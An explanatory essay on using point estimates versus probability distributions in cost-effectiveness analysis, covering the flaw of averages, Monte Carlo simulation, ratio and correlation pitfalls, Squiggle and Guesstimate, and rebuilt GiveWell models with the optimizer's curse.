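# Point estimates and probability distributions in cost-effectiveness analysis

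## Point estimates, the flaw of averages and Monte Carlo models

A cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good an intervention does per unit of money. Health services use these analyses to decide which drugs to pay for, charity evaluators use them to compare programmes, and some researchers have applied them to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Most of the inputs are uncertain, but analysts usually choose one number for each and multiply. Critics argue that the result can misstate how much good to expect on average, and that it conceals how unsure the analyst is. They would instead give each input a range of values and have a computer run the calculation thousands of times.

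Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a year in a region, and a vaccination programme costing $1 million a year would prevent 10 percent of those deaths. The usual practice is to multiply the number of deaths by the programme's effect and divide by its cost, which gives 200 deaths averted per million dollars, or $5,000 per death averted.

Each of the three inputs is a point estimate, a single number used for an uncertain quantity. One input is that the programme will prevent 10 percent of the deaths, but an analyst might think anything from 4 to 25 percent plausible, with the lower part of that range more likely than the upper. A probability distribution describes such beliefs by giving the values a quantity might take and how likely each is. Its mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Its median is the value that the quantity is equally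 likely to be above or below, and its mode is the most likely value.

The mean, median and mode coincide in a symmetrical bell curve but differ when a distribution has a long tail of high values, as a lognormal distribution does (a distribution of positive values whose logarithms follow a bell curve). Suppose the effect of the vaccination programme is lognormal, with a 5 percent chance of being below 4 percent and a 5 percent chance of being above 25 percent. The mode is then about 7.3 percent, the median 10 percent and the mean 11.7 percent. An analyst's "best guess" might be any of the three, and the result ranges from under 150 deaths averted per million dollars using the mode to more than 230 using the mean.

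### The flaw of averages

Sam Savage, a researcher at Stanford University, gave the problem with single numbers its popular name, "the flaw of averages." In his newspaper article *The Flaw of Averages*, Savage (2000) wrote, "Plans based on the assumption that average conditions will occur are usually wrong." He illustrated this with a joke about a statistician who drowned while fording a river that was, on average, three feet deep.

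The article's main example is a retirement plan that invests $200,000 in the S&P 500, an index of American shares that had returned about 14 percent a year on average since 1952, and withdraws $32,000 a year. Savage estimated that a steady 14 percent return would sustain those withdrawals for 20 years, then reran the plan with the index's actual returns. A fund that started in 1973 ran out of money in 8 years, and one that started in 1976 in 10. Funds that started in 1974 and 1975 had the same average return, 15.4 percent, yet the 1974 fund lasted the full 20 years and the 1975 fund only 13. The order of the good and bad years made the difference, because a fund that shrinks early has little left to grow in the good years. Savage did not present these runs as a rigorous study, but they show that the average return alone does not determine how long a fund lasts.

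A second article titled "The Flaw of Averages" (Savage, 2002) brought the argument to readers of the *Harvard Business Review*. In its example, a company sells a perishable antibiotic and stocks 5,000 units a month because that is the average demand. The boss needs a demand forecast to budget for inventory costs. The product manager offers him a distribution, but the boss insists on a single number, so the manager gives him 5,000.

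Suppose demand is equally likely to be 4,000, 5,000 or 6,000 units, each unsold unit costs $20 in spoilage, and each missing unit costs $60 in rush delivery. If the company stocks 5,000 units, the average demand, its inventory cost is zero when demand is average. But a month of low demand costs $20,000 and a month of high demand costs $60,000, so the average monthly cost is about $26,700. The surpluses and shortages do not cancel out, because both cost money. As Savage points out, the boss has also stocked the wrong amount. Stocking 6,000 units would reduce the average cost to $20,000, because a missing unit costs more than an unsold one.

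Savage later separated a weak form of the flaw from a strong form. In the weak form, the planner ignores the spread of possible outcomes around the average. Officials in Orange County, California, did this in 1994, when they managed the county's investments around one expected path for interest rates. That path may have been a fair average, but it did not measure the risk. According to Savage, the known range of rates implied a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion or more, and the county did lose that much.

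In the strong form, the average itself is wrong. The antibiotic budget is an example, and so is a microchip plant in Savage's newspaper article. Demand for a new chip will be between 50,000 and 150,000 units, with an average of 100,000. The company plans a plant that can make 100,000 and reports the profit at that level of sales, $10 million, as the average profit. Lower demand would cut the profit, but higher demand could not raise it because the plant would already be running at capacity, so the average profit must be below $10 million. For a charitable funder, the weak form means not knowing how likely a programme is to disappoint. The strong form is more serious, because the funder may rank programmes in the wrong order even if it cares only about the average.

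The mathematics behind the strong form is Jensen's inequality. Savage (2026), in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, recalls that his father, a mathematical statistician, pointed it out to him before his first course in probability, and that he himself chose a different name for it in order not to frighten his readers. In words: if a function is curved, its value at the average input generally differs from the average of its values. In symbols, with E[ ] for the expected value, X for the uncertain input and f for the function:

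- E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) when f is convex (it curves upward)
- E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]) when f is concave (it curves downward)
- E[f(X)] = f(E[X]) when f is a straight line

The antibiotic's inventory cost is convex because it rises on both sides of 5,000 units, so the average cost exceeds the cost at average demand. The chip maker's profit rises and then levels off, which makes it concave, so the average profit is lower than the profit at average demand. Savage states the rule for all nonlinear functions, which is slightly too strong when there are several inputs. Multiplication is nonlinear, but the mean of a product equals the product of the means if the inputs are independent.

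### Monte Carlo simulation

Savage's remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which dates from the development of the atomic bomb. The analyst first gives each input a range, commonly from the 5th percentile (the value it has a 5 percent chance of falling below) to the 95th. In the vaccination case, the ranges might be 1,000 to 4,000 deaths a year, an effect of 4 to 25 percent, and a cost of $0.8 million to $1.25 million.

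Each range then needs a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution suits a positive quantity that could be several times larger or smaller than the middle guess. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1, so it suits proportions. A triangular distribution needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. *Diagnostic accuracy of 1p/19q codeletion tests in oligodendroglioma*, a study of genetic tests for a type of brain tumour, used triangular distributions for costs and beta distributions for test accuracy. For simplicity, the vaccination case uses independent lognormal distributions for all three inputs.

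The computer now draws one random value for each input and calculates the result. The first draw might be 1,500 deaths, an effect of 6 percent and a cost of $0.9 million, which gives 100 deaths averted per million dollars. The second might be 2,600 deaths, 20 percent and $1.04 million, which gives 500. The computer repeats this many times (10,000 in the tumour study) and keeps every result. With too few repetitions, the answer depends heavily on chance. In the vaccination case, the average of 100 draws would typically differ from the true mean by about 21 deaths, and the average of 10,000 draws by about 2.

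The results form a distribution with a mean of about 258 deaths averted per million dollars and a median of 200, and 90 percent of them lie between 62 and 645. The original calculation gave 200, more than a fifth below the mean, because its three point estimates were medians of skewed distributions. In the stored draws, uncertainty about the programme's effect accounts for about 61 percent of the variance in the result (measured on a logarithmic scale), uncertainty about the number of deaths for 35 percent, and uncertainty about the cost for only 4 percent.

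Deterministic sensitivity analysis, as the primer *Health Economic Assessment* calls it, is an older way to show uncertainty that needs no random draws. The analyst changes one input at a time, or sets every input to its most pessimistic value and then to its most optimistic. Changing one input at a time is a good way to find the influential ones, but setting all of them to their extremes together is misleading. In the vaccination case, it gives a range of 32 to 1,250 deaths averted per million dollars, which is far wider than the simulated range, and the chance that all three inputs fall in their worst 5 percent together is 1 in 8,000.

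The spread of results also indicates how much further research would be worth. Suppose the funder has $10 million and could instead support a proven programme that averts 150 deaths per million dollars with certainty. The vaccination programme has the higher mean, 258, so a funder who wants to save the most lives on average should choose it, but it averts fewer than 150 in about 34 percent of the draws. A funder who could learn the true figure in advance would switch to the proven programme in those cases and avert about 275 deaths per million dollars on average. The gain of 17 deaths per million is the value of perfect information. The funder could therefore spend up to about $630,000 of its $10 million on research without averting fewer deaths on average, and most of that money should go to measuring the vaccination programme's effect. This is an upper limit, because real studies leave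 some uncertainty. If the proven programme averted only 20 deaths per million dollars, it would be the better choice in hardly any draws, and research would be worth almost nothing, however wide the spread.

### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis in health economics

Health economists adopted this method, which they call probabilistic sensitivity analysis, well before charity evaluators took an interest in it. By 2005, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, had begun to require it with every cost-effectiveness model it received (Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2005, *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*).

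Using average inputs can mislead because many medical models are far from linear. A Markov model, for instance, moves patients between states such as well, ill and dead each year, so it applies the same yearly probability repeatedly. If patients' yearly chance of survival is equally likely to be 80 or 90 percent, a model that uses the average, 85 percent, predicts that 19.7 percent of them will survive ten years, whereas the average of the predictions at 80 and 90 percent is 22.8 percent. Wilson (2021), in *Methodological Note*, argues on these grounds that health economists should always report expected costs and outcomes, which a single run of a nonlinear model at its mean inputs does not produce.

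NICE now takes nearly the same position. Its manual, last reviewed on 31 March 2026, directs its committees to take their preferred estimate from a probabilistic analysis when possible, unless the model is linear. Anyone who submits a single-run result instead has to justify it. NICE also asks for enough runs to make random error small, evidence on how inputs are correlated, and the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). That probability is useful, but it doesn't show how large the loss from a wrong decision would be. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* makes a similar criticism of the curves on which health economists plot it.

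NICE wants each distribution to represent the available evidence, but analysts sometimes have little evidence to go on. *What is the economic burden of delayed axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, a British study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, followed the NICE standard with 1,000 runs, but varied an input by 20 percent in either direction when it had no confidence interval for it. Such a range reflects a convention more than anything known about the input.

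### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Outside health economics, simulation used to require expensive Excel add-ins or some skill in statistical programming. In December 2015, Ozzie Gooen announced Guesstimate, a free web application, on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Guesstimate looks like a spreadsheet, but a cell can hold a range as well as a number. The user enters a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the browser takes about 5,000 samples for every calculation. Early users soon asked for more skewed distributions, and Gooen agreed that the tool needed them. One user also noticed that an example model gave a suspiciously narrow range, perhaps because some of its inputs were still single numbers.

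Large models were awkward in Guesstimate. Squiggle, a small programming language, copes with them better. It comes from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Gooen founded in 2019. The whole vaccination model fits on one line of it, and a second line reads off the mean, the median and the 95th percentile:

```
result = (1000 to 4000) * (0.04 to 0.25) / (0.8 to 1.25)
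[mean(result), median(result), quantile(result, 0.95)]
```

Squiggle's *Dist* reference page defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal distribution, with the numbers on either side as its 5th and 95th percentiles. The shorthand doesn't accept zero or negative values. This is convenient for populations and costs, but it would be a mistake to use "to" for the effect of a programme that might do harm, because it rules out negative effects. The analyst would have to choose another distribution by name.

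The EA Forum's *Squiggle* page dates the language's public announcement to August 2022 and lists more than thirty related posts, on subjects from nuclear risk to leaving a job. At launch, Squiggle's developers warned that it ran slowly on large models and was harder than Guesstimate for people who do not program. They also said it probably contained mathematical bugs and advised users to check any critical number with other software. Squiggle could not perform Bayesian inference, which uses data to update a distribution. Instead, users write down their beliefs and calculate what follows from them. Squiggle Hub, a site for publishing models, followed in August 2023, and *Announcing Squiggle Hub* mentioned future support for models that could import one another's code.

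Even subject experts often made errors writing Squiggle code, and in January 2025 QURI released Squiggle AI, in which a language model drafts the code from a plain-language request. Gooen reported that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. He also warned that the drafts tended to be overconfident and to omit important factors, and that repeated runs on the same question often produced very different results. He advised generating several drafts and distrusting the default distributions. QURI later moved the tool to newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported better code, though better code does not by itself make the ranges more accurate.

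In 2026 Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In his announcement, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he promised to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub running with security updates, and said there was enough committed funding to do so for at least four years. QURI has no full-time staff left and plans no new software. In the comments, Gooen doubted that Squiggle offered enough to win over a large company, given how much language models had changed the trade-offs among decision-making tools.

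## When multiplying best guesses gives the wrong answer, and when it does not

In the vaccination case, three best guesses gave 200 deaths averted per million dollars, while the simulation gave 258. Multiplication did not cause the gap. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y:

- E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is the average, over all the possibilities, of X's deviation from its mean multiplied by Y's deviation from its mean. It is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The formula comes from writing each quantity as its mean plus a deviation and multiplying out. Two of the four resulting terms contain a single deviation, and these average to zero because deviations from a mean always do. That leaves the product of the means plus the covariance.

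Multiplying the means of two uncorrelated inputs gives exactly the expected value of their product, however wide or skewed their distributions. With three or more inputs, full independence is needed, because inputs can be uncorrelated in every pair and still be dependent as a group. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the inputs are correlated. Using the means of the vaccination inputs (2,186 deaths, 11.68 percent and $1.009 million) instead of the medians gives 253, within 2 percent of the simulated answer. The remaining difference comes from dividing by an uncertain cost.

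### Medians used as means

Asked for one number to stand for a range of 1 to 10, many analysts take the geometric mean of the two ends, about 3.2. If the distribution is lognormal and the ends are its 5th and 95th percentiles, 3.2 is the median. The mean is higher:

- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. For a 90 percent interval, it equals ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29. An interval of 1 to 10 has a σ of 0.70 and a mean of 4.04, 28 percent above the median. The gap between the median and the mean compounds when several such factors are multiplied, as this table shows for three independent factors.

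| | Each factor 1 to 10 | Each factor 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each factor | 3.2 | 10 |
| Mean of each factor | 4.04 | 26.6 |
| Product of the medians | 32 | 1,000 |
| True mean of the product | 66 | 18,900 |
| True 90 percent interval | 4 to 232 | 19 to 54,000 |
| Interval from multiplying the ends | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

Multiplying medians understates the expected value about twofold in the first column and 19-fold in the second. A funder who compared a well-studied programme with a speculative one this way would therefore unintentionally penalise the speculative one heavily.

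Multiplying the ends of the intervals exaggerates the uncertainty, as it did in the vaccination case. Vasco Grilo's *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* gives the correct rule for lognormal factors. If there are N factors and the upper end of each interval is r times the lower end, the upper end of the product's interval is r^√N times its lower end. For three factors with r = 100, that ratio is about 2,900, whereas multiplying the ends gives a million.

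The true mean is also a poor forecast of what will happen. In the second column, the product falls below its mean 89 percent of the time, because a few very large results raise the mean. A funder who chooses such projects by their expected value should expect most of them to fall short of it.

Multiplying best guesses introduces little error when the ranges are narrow. For three independent factors that each range from 8 to 12, multiplying the medians understates the mean by only about 2 percent. How narrow a range can be depends on the information available. *Making better estimates with scarce information* (2023) contrasts the fuel cost of a road trip, which its author could estimate from narrow ranges, with the number of planets in the galaxy that could harbour intelligent life, which required very wide ones.

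### Correlated inputs

Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that each has a mean of 2. If they are independent, their product is 1, 3, 3 or 9 with equal chance, and its mean is 4. If they always move together, the product is 1 or 9 and the mean is 5. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 3.

Switching from point estimates to distributions does not fix this. A simulation that draws the two factors separately will return a mean of 4 in all three cases, because separate draws leave out the link between the factors. In the table's first column, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of factors would raise the mean of the product from 66 to about 138. Perfect correlation would raise it to about 287, and only then would the interval run from 1 to 1,000.

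The same mistake occurs with chains of probabilities. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gave an extreme example. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, but someone who multiplied 100 factors of one-third would get about 2 in 10⁴⁸. If the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so every later factor should be 1.

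Sometimes the analyst cannot find out the correlation. Economists who estimate the marginal value of public funds (a policy's benefit to recipients divided by its net cost to the government) often take the two figures from published studies without access to the underlying data. They know each estimate and its standard error but not how the errors are related. *Valid Inference on Functions of Causal Effects in the Absence of Microdata* (Vohra, 2024) shows how to calculate an interval from that information alone by allowing for the worst case. A charity analyst could do something similar by running a model with a strong positive correlation between the uncertain inputs, then again with a strong negative one.

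### Dividing by an uncertain number

Cost-effectiveness is a ratio, and the mean of 1/X is not 1 divided by the mean of X. For a lognormal quantity, the first is exp(σ²) times the second. That makes it 2 percent larger for the cost of the vaccination programme, 63 percent larger for a cost with an interval of 1 to 10, and about seven times as large for an interval of 1 to 100.

A simulation can give a badly wrong answer even when every input is right. In *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, Lorenzo Buonanno (2022) imagined an intervention that costs exactly $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, so a donor pays $100 per expected life. Guesstimate calculated a mean cost per life of about $3,400.

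The software had averaged three costs per life: $10,000, $100 and about $50. Their mean is $3,383, but it gives the case with one life saved as much weight as the case with 199. A funder who paid for three such interventions, one of each kind, would spend $30,000 and save 300 lives, or $100 per life. Donors need this figure, which the calculation with averages gives, and have no reason to use the simulation's $3,383.

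Looking at the range does not always reveal the problem. In another of Buonanno's examples, a $10,000 intervention has a 4.8 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2 percent chance of saving one. The 5th and 95th percentiles are both $10,000 per life, although the expected number of lives saved is about 49. He suspected that the outcomes of deworming and policy work might be distributed this way. He also found the error in published estimates. In a review of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, correcting it changed one result by an order of magnitude.

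The simplest remedy is to report good done per dollar, which keeps the uncertain effect out of the denominator. This measure also suits the donor's decision, a point made in a comment on *My cost-effectiveness unit* that quotes older posts from Giving What We Can. A shopper who wants one chocolate bar compares prices, but a donor usually has a sum of money and wants to know how much good it can do.

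Uncertain costs are harder to handle. Buonanno at first wrongly recommended dividing the mean cost by the mean effect in every case, until commenters persuaded him otherwise. Suppose an intervention always saves one life but is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A donor who agrees to pay for one run, whatever it costs, expects to spend $1,000 to save one life. A donor who gives a fixed $6,000 to an intervention that can be repeated will fund 600 runs, 6 runs or about 3. That saves 203 lives on average, at about $30 per life. More than 98 percent of those lives come from the case in which a run costs $10, so the $30 figure holds only if the intervention could be repeated 600 times at that price.

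Commenters on *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* traced much of the disagreement to the word "cost," which some had used for the total a donor spends and others for the price of one unit. If the budget is fixed and the programme is repeatable, the analyst should average the effect per dollar. If a campaign will keep spending until it changes a particular law, it is better to divide the expected effect by the expected cost.

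One of Buonanno's commenters thought the answer also depended on the kind of uncertainty. If the number of lives saved varies randomly from one run to the next, good and bad runs offset each other and the overall cost approaches $100 per life. If the intervention always saves the same number but nobody knows which, repeating it doesn't average out the uncertainty, and the commenter concluded that the expected cost per life stays near $3,400. In both situations, though, $10,000 saves 100 lives on average. The second is riskier because a funder might spend millions at $10,000 per life, unless it checks the results of the first run and stops.

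Ratios cause another problem when the denominator can be close to zero or negative. If an analyst gives an effect a normal distribution with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 10, the effect has a 2 percent chance of being negative. Dividing by it produces a few very large positive and negative results, and the average does not converge however many draws the computer takes, because the ratio has no mean. Health economists often meet this problem because a new treatment may turn out worse than the old one. A treatment that saves £1,000 and adds 0.05 quality-adjusted life years has the same cost-effectiveness ratio, minus £20,000 per year gained, as one that costs £1,000 more and loses 0.05 years.

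Many of them therefore use net benefit, which puts a money value on the health gained and subtracts the cost. At £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the net benefit is £2,250 for the good treatment and minus £2,250 for the bad one. Net benefit also involves no division, so its mean depends only on the mean effect and the mean cost.

### Thresholds and diminishing returns

Other curved steps in a model break the rule for the reason Jensen's inequality gives, and a threshold is the most extreme case. Suppose a candidate is expected to lose an election by 1,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 2,000 votes, and a campaign would win the candidate another 100. Using point estimates, the candidate still loses by 900 votes, so the campaign achieves nothing. If the margin follows a bell curve, the campaign has about a 1.8 percent chance of changing a loss into a win, which could be worth a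 lot of money.

Diminishing returns have a milder effect. The good that a dollar does in 2028 depends on how much other donors spend in the same field, and its average value differs from its value at the average level of spending. An analyst can still handle this in one part of the model, by using a distribution for other donors' spending, calculating the mean value of a dollar, and using that number in the rest of the model.

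### The defence of point estimates

Despite these exceptions, single numbers work well in many models. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), who researches donation opportunities in AI safety, makes this case in the LessWrong post *You can just multiply point estimates (if you only care about EV)*. He requires that the point estimates be means, that the inputs be uncorrelated, and that the model only add and multiply. He makes exceptions for questions like the one about spending in 2028, and he warns about 1/E[X].

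Stein-Perlman usually finds it more natural to estimate a mean directly than to draw a distribution and work out its mean. Single numbers also make a model easier to read. Two people can compare their figures for the same input and notice when one of them has contradicted themselves. When a range matters, he often prefers a few scenarios, each with a probability and a value, to a continuous curve. His post *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding projects many times better than the minimum standard for funding. If so, a twofold error will often leave the decision unchanged, but a 19-fold error might change it.

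Grilo reaches a similar position through algebra. If one input in a denominator is the problem, he simulates only that input, takes the mean of its reciprocal and multiplies it by the means of the other inputs. He has run many full Monte Carlo simulations but has mostly stopped. For a programme whose benefits would last 3 to 30 years, he would use the lognormal mean of 12.1 years rather than the median of 9.5. He considers spread important when it changes the mean, as it does when an analyst pools several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

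Stein-Perlman's most serious worry is about tails. An analyst who is unsure of a probability might type "0.01 to 1" into Squiggle, which treats this as a lognormal distribution and so gives the probability a 5 percent chance of being greater than 1. Those impossible values contribute about 40 percent of the mean, which is 0.27. The mean falls to 0.21 if the analyst caps the values at 1, and to 0.17 if the analyst discards everything above 1. Even when every value in the tail is possible, the mean is sensitive to small changes in the interval. Few people can say whether 1 to 100 or 0.5 to 200 better describes their beliefs, but switching from the first to the second doubles the mean while leaving the median at 10. Doing so for three factors increases the mean of their product almost eightfold.

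Long tails also increase the random error of a simulation, which was small in the vaccination case. In the example with three factors of 1 to 100, more than half of the mean comes from the highest 1 percent of results. A run of 5,000 draws, roughly what Guesstimate uses, contains only about 50 of those results, and the standard error of the estimated mean is about 27 percent of the mean. Reducing that to 5 percent would take more than 140,000 draws, whereas the lognormal formula gives the exact mean without simulation.

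Stein-Perlman encountered this when multiplying three factors, each spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 10,000. Each has a mean of 1,086, so the mean of the product is 1.28 billion, but Squiggle reported 976 million because it took too few samples. He was more concerned that users might not notice that each factor's mean was 1,086. Someone who chooses such a distribution may have a typical value near 100 in mind, and would reject a mean of 1,086 if they saw it.

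One commenter on the post agreed that independent inputs with the right means cannot give the wrong expected value, and attributed wrong answers to mistakes people make in practice. Another accepted the algebra but doubted that serious decisions often meet its conditions, because real problems involve skewed quantities, nonlinear steps and correlations. This commenter added that a careful analyst could turn each shared cause into a separate input, but probably hasn't. Stein-Perlman thinks most of the inputs in his own estimates are independent. As exceptions, he pairs Congress's willingness to act on AI safety with the president's, and the result in one swing district with the party balance in the House of Representatives. But an analyst who overlooks such correlations will get the wrong answer from a simulation too.

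Skewed quantities are a better reason to use distributions. To estimate the mean of a long-tailed quantity, people have to think about the tail, and writing down a range is one way to make them do it. Grilo partly agrees, since he thinks it is easier to be overconfident about a bare figure of 0.1 percent than about the same figure with an interval of 0.03 to 0.3 percent. Neither side has tested whether people estimate means more accurately when they estimate them directly or when they start from a range, and the answer may depend on the person and the quantity.

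Some critics also reject the condition in the post's title, "if you only care about EV." One commenter argued that almost nobody is neutral about risk, and that a funder who ignores the spread of possible outcomes may keep making favourable bets until it has lost everything. For other questions, the expected value is the wrong quantity. For example, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy could be in the millions even if there is a good chance that humans are alone.

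Stein-Perlman replied that the analyst should measure outcomes in units of how much they matter, so that a loss that would ruin the funder counts for more than its dollar value. The funder can then maximise expected value without ignoring risk. But the conversion from dollars or lives into those units is nonlinear, so the mean of the converted values depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. An analyst who accounts for risk this way has to estimate that mean directly, which is hard to do by intuition, or go back to using distributions.

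## GiveWell's spreadsheets rebuilt with distributions

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, publishes models of the kind Stein-Perlman defends. At their simplest, they use the same formula as the vaccination case. GiveWell states the result as a multiple of what the same money would achieve if given as cash to poor households through another charity, GiveDirectly, so "10x" means ten times as much good per dollar. In an earlier blog post, *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?*, GiveWell conceded that some inputs were highly debatable, including the weight given to health relative to income. The spreadsheets still used single numbers, and between 2019 and 2022 several outsiders rebuilt them with distributions.

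### The rebuilt models

Cole Haus rewrote GiveWell's models in Python in 2019. Haus gave every uncertain input the same 90 percent interval, from 20 percent below GiveWell's figure to 20 percent above it, to keep personal opinions out of the results. Ranges that narrow hardly change a mean, so the ranking was the more interesting result. Haus combined the charities in one large model and measured how much the ranking in each draw differed from GiveWell's. Some draws changed the order. Inputs that affected only one charity mattered most, because a shared input, such as the value of extra income, tends to raise or lower several charities together.

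One reader objected that Haus had proposed a complicated method without showing that GiveWell's estimates were sensitive to the use of point estimates. Haus replied that if readers accepted the 20 percent ranges, they should also accept that other rankings were plausible. But few people would accept the same 20 percent range for the price of a bed net and the effect of deworming on adult incomes, because they are more certain about the price.

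*Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Nolan, 2022) gives each input in a single GiveWell model its own range. Sam Nolan, one of Squiggle's developers, spent about 40 hours converting the spreadsheet, using data where there was enough and guessing the other ranges with the help of an experienced forecaster. The estimated cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year averaged $469, with a 95 percent interval of $131 to $1,185. Nolan considered this ninefold range fairly narrow for a charity.

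The $469 figure is an average of costs per doubling, so it has the same fault Buonanno found in other estimates. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the average number of doublings per dollar corresponds to about $340 per doubling, which is the better figure for a donor with a fixed budget.

Nolan also found an inconsistency in the spreadsheet, which a careful reader could have found without using distributions. When GiveWell calculated how much to discount future income, it assumed that each doubling of a person's consumption does less good than the one before, so that two doublings are worth 1.66 times as much as one, but when it calculated the benefit of the transfers, it counted two doublings as exactly twice as good as one. Most transfers raise consumption by less than a doubling, so using the first assumption throughout makes them look better, and it reduced the average cost by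 11 percent. A commenter doubted the change because some of the evidence for it came from Britain, where incomes are more than 20 times as high as in Kenya.

In *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022), Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness modeller at a large pharmaceutical company who posts as Froolow, applied health economics methods to most of GiveWell's top charities. He rebuilt a model with at least 124 inputs and ran a probabilistic sensitivity analysis of 500 draws. In GiveWell's own figures, Sightsavers, which treats parasitic worms, ranked slightly ahead of Helen Keller International (vitamin A supplements) and the Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets). In the simulation, Sightsavers and Helen Keller each came first in about a third of the draws. Bates concluded that any of the charities except GiveDirectly could be the best.

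The ranking by average also changed, with Helen Keller and the Against Malaria Foundation overtaking Sightsavers. Bates tentatively attributed this to the discount rate (how much less a future benefit counts than a present one), which GiveWell set at 4 percent and he varied from 0 to 6 percent. That range is centred on 3 percent, so he had lowered the typical value as well as adding a spread, and a single-number model might have produced the same ranking at 3 percent. He had set most of the ranges by gut feeling, at 5, 20 or 50 percent on either side of GiveWell's figures, and he warned readers not to act on the results until GiveWell supplied its own ranges.

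Bates's essay also uses a simpler technique that needs no distributions. Nets may prevent some deaths that doctors attribute to other diseases, and Bates calculated how many of these deaths nets would have to prevent, for each malaria death prevented, for the Against Malaria Foundation to match Sightsavers in cost-effectiveness. The result was 1.44. According to Bates, GiveWell considered 1.0 the highest plausible value, so the exact figure was not worth researching. He presented the case as an error in GiveWell's model, but GiveWell disagreed, explaining that it had estimated the effects of its two malaria charities on mortality in different ways.

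In October 2022, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao published *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, the best test of whether the point estimates were biased. They spent about 300 hours converting five of GiveWell's models to Squiggle and gave each input a distribution whose mean was GiveWell's figure. Any change in the average result should therefore come from nonlinear steps in the models. The table gives the results in doublings of one person's yearly consumption, or the equivalent in other benefits, per $1,000.

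| Charity | GiveWell's figure | Simulated mean | 95 percent interval | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 54.1 | 61.1 | 46.5 to 81.9 | +12.8% |
| New Incentives | 45.8 | 52.1 | 13.9 to 117 | +13.8% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 37.5 | 38.4 | 23.4 to 61.6 | +2.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 31.0 | 31.8 | 19.6 to 45.2 | +2.5% |
| GiveDirectly | 3.35 | 3.59 | 1.67 to 6.82 | +7% |

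Simulation raised the means by 2 to 14 percent and left the ranking unchanged. The strong form of the flaw of averages was present in GiveWell's models, but it was too small to affect a decision. The simulation was useful for showing the spread of possible results, especially for New Incentives, which pays parents to have their children vaccinated.

The intervals may understate the true uncertainty, because when a model produced very long tails or a significant chance of harm, the three assumed that they had made a mistake and "fixed" it. Their interval for GiveDirectly spans only a factor of four, whereas the interval in Nolan's model of the same charity a few months earlier spanned a factor of nine.

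Nolan and colleagues also estimated that perfect information about the five charities would be worth at most 11.3 percent of GiveWell's budget. Almost all of that value came from New Incentives, which had a good chance of being either the best of the five or much worse than it looked. The true limit is probably lower because they modeled each charity separately. The same draw could give a child's life a high value for one charity and a low value for another, which made the charities seem to differ more than they could.

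### The optimizer's curse

Noah Haber argued in "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem" that distributions might change which programmes a funder should choose, even if they barely change the averages. The essay won a joint first prize of $20,000 in the Change Our Mind contest, which GiveWell held in 2022 to attract criticism of its models.

Haber objected to GiveWell's practice of funding programmes whose best estimate clears a bar, however uncertain the estimate. Suppose the bar is 10x and every programme is really worth 5x. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a programme has a 16 percent chance of clearing the bar by luck. With a standard deviation of 15, the chance is 37 percent. The funder will therefore tend to choose programmes with poor evidence. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends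 to be overestimated. If the funder compared ten of the better-studied programmes, the highest estimate would be 12.7x on average.

Haber recommended simulating each model and basing the decision on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, or on the probability that the programme is more cost-effective than cash transfers. Under either rule, wide uncertainty counts against a programme.

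James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the curse in 2006, had proposed a different remedy, which Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) quotes. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution of how good programmes of this kind usually are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves:

- corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)
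- w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5x and a standard deviation of 5. An estimate of 15x with a standard deviation of 5 gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 25), or one half, and shrinks to 10x. An estimate of 20x with a standard deviation of 15 gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 225), or one tenth, and shrinks to 6.5x. The programme with the higher original estimate is now the worse choice, even for a funder who is indifferent to risk.

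This correction applies when a range describes only the error in a study or a model, because such a range still has to be combined with a prior. If the range already expresses everything the analyst believes about a programme, including how good such programmes usually are, it needs no shrinking and its mean is the right number to use. The correction is therefore consistent with the earlier result that multiplying medians undervalues uncertain programmes.

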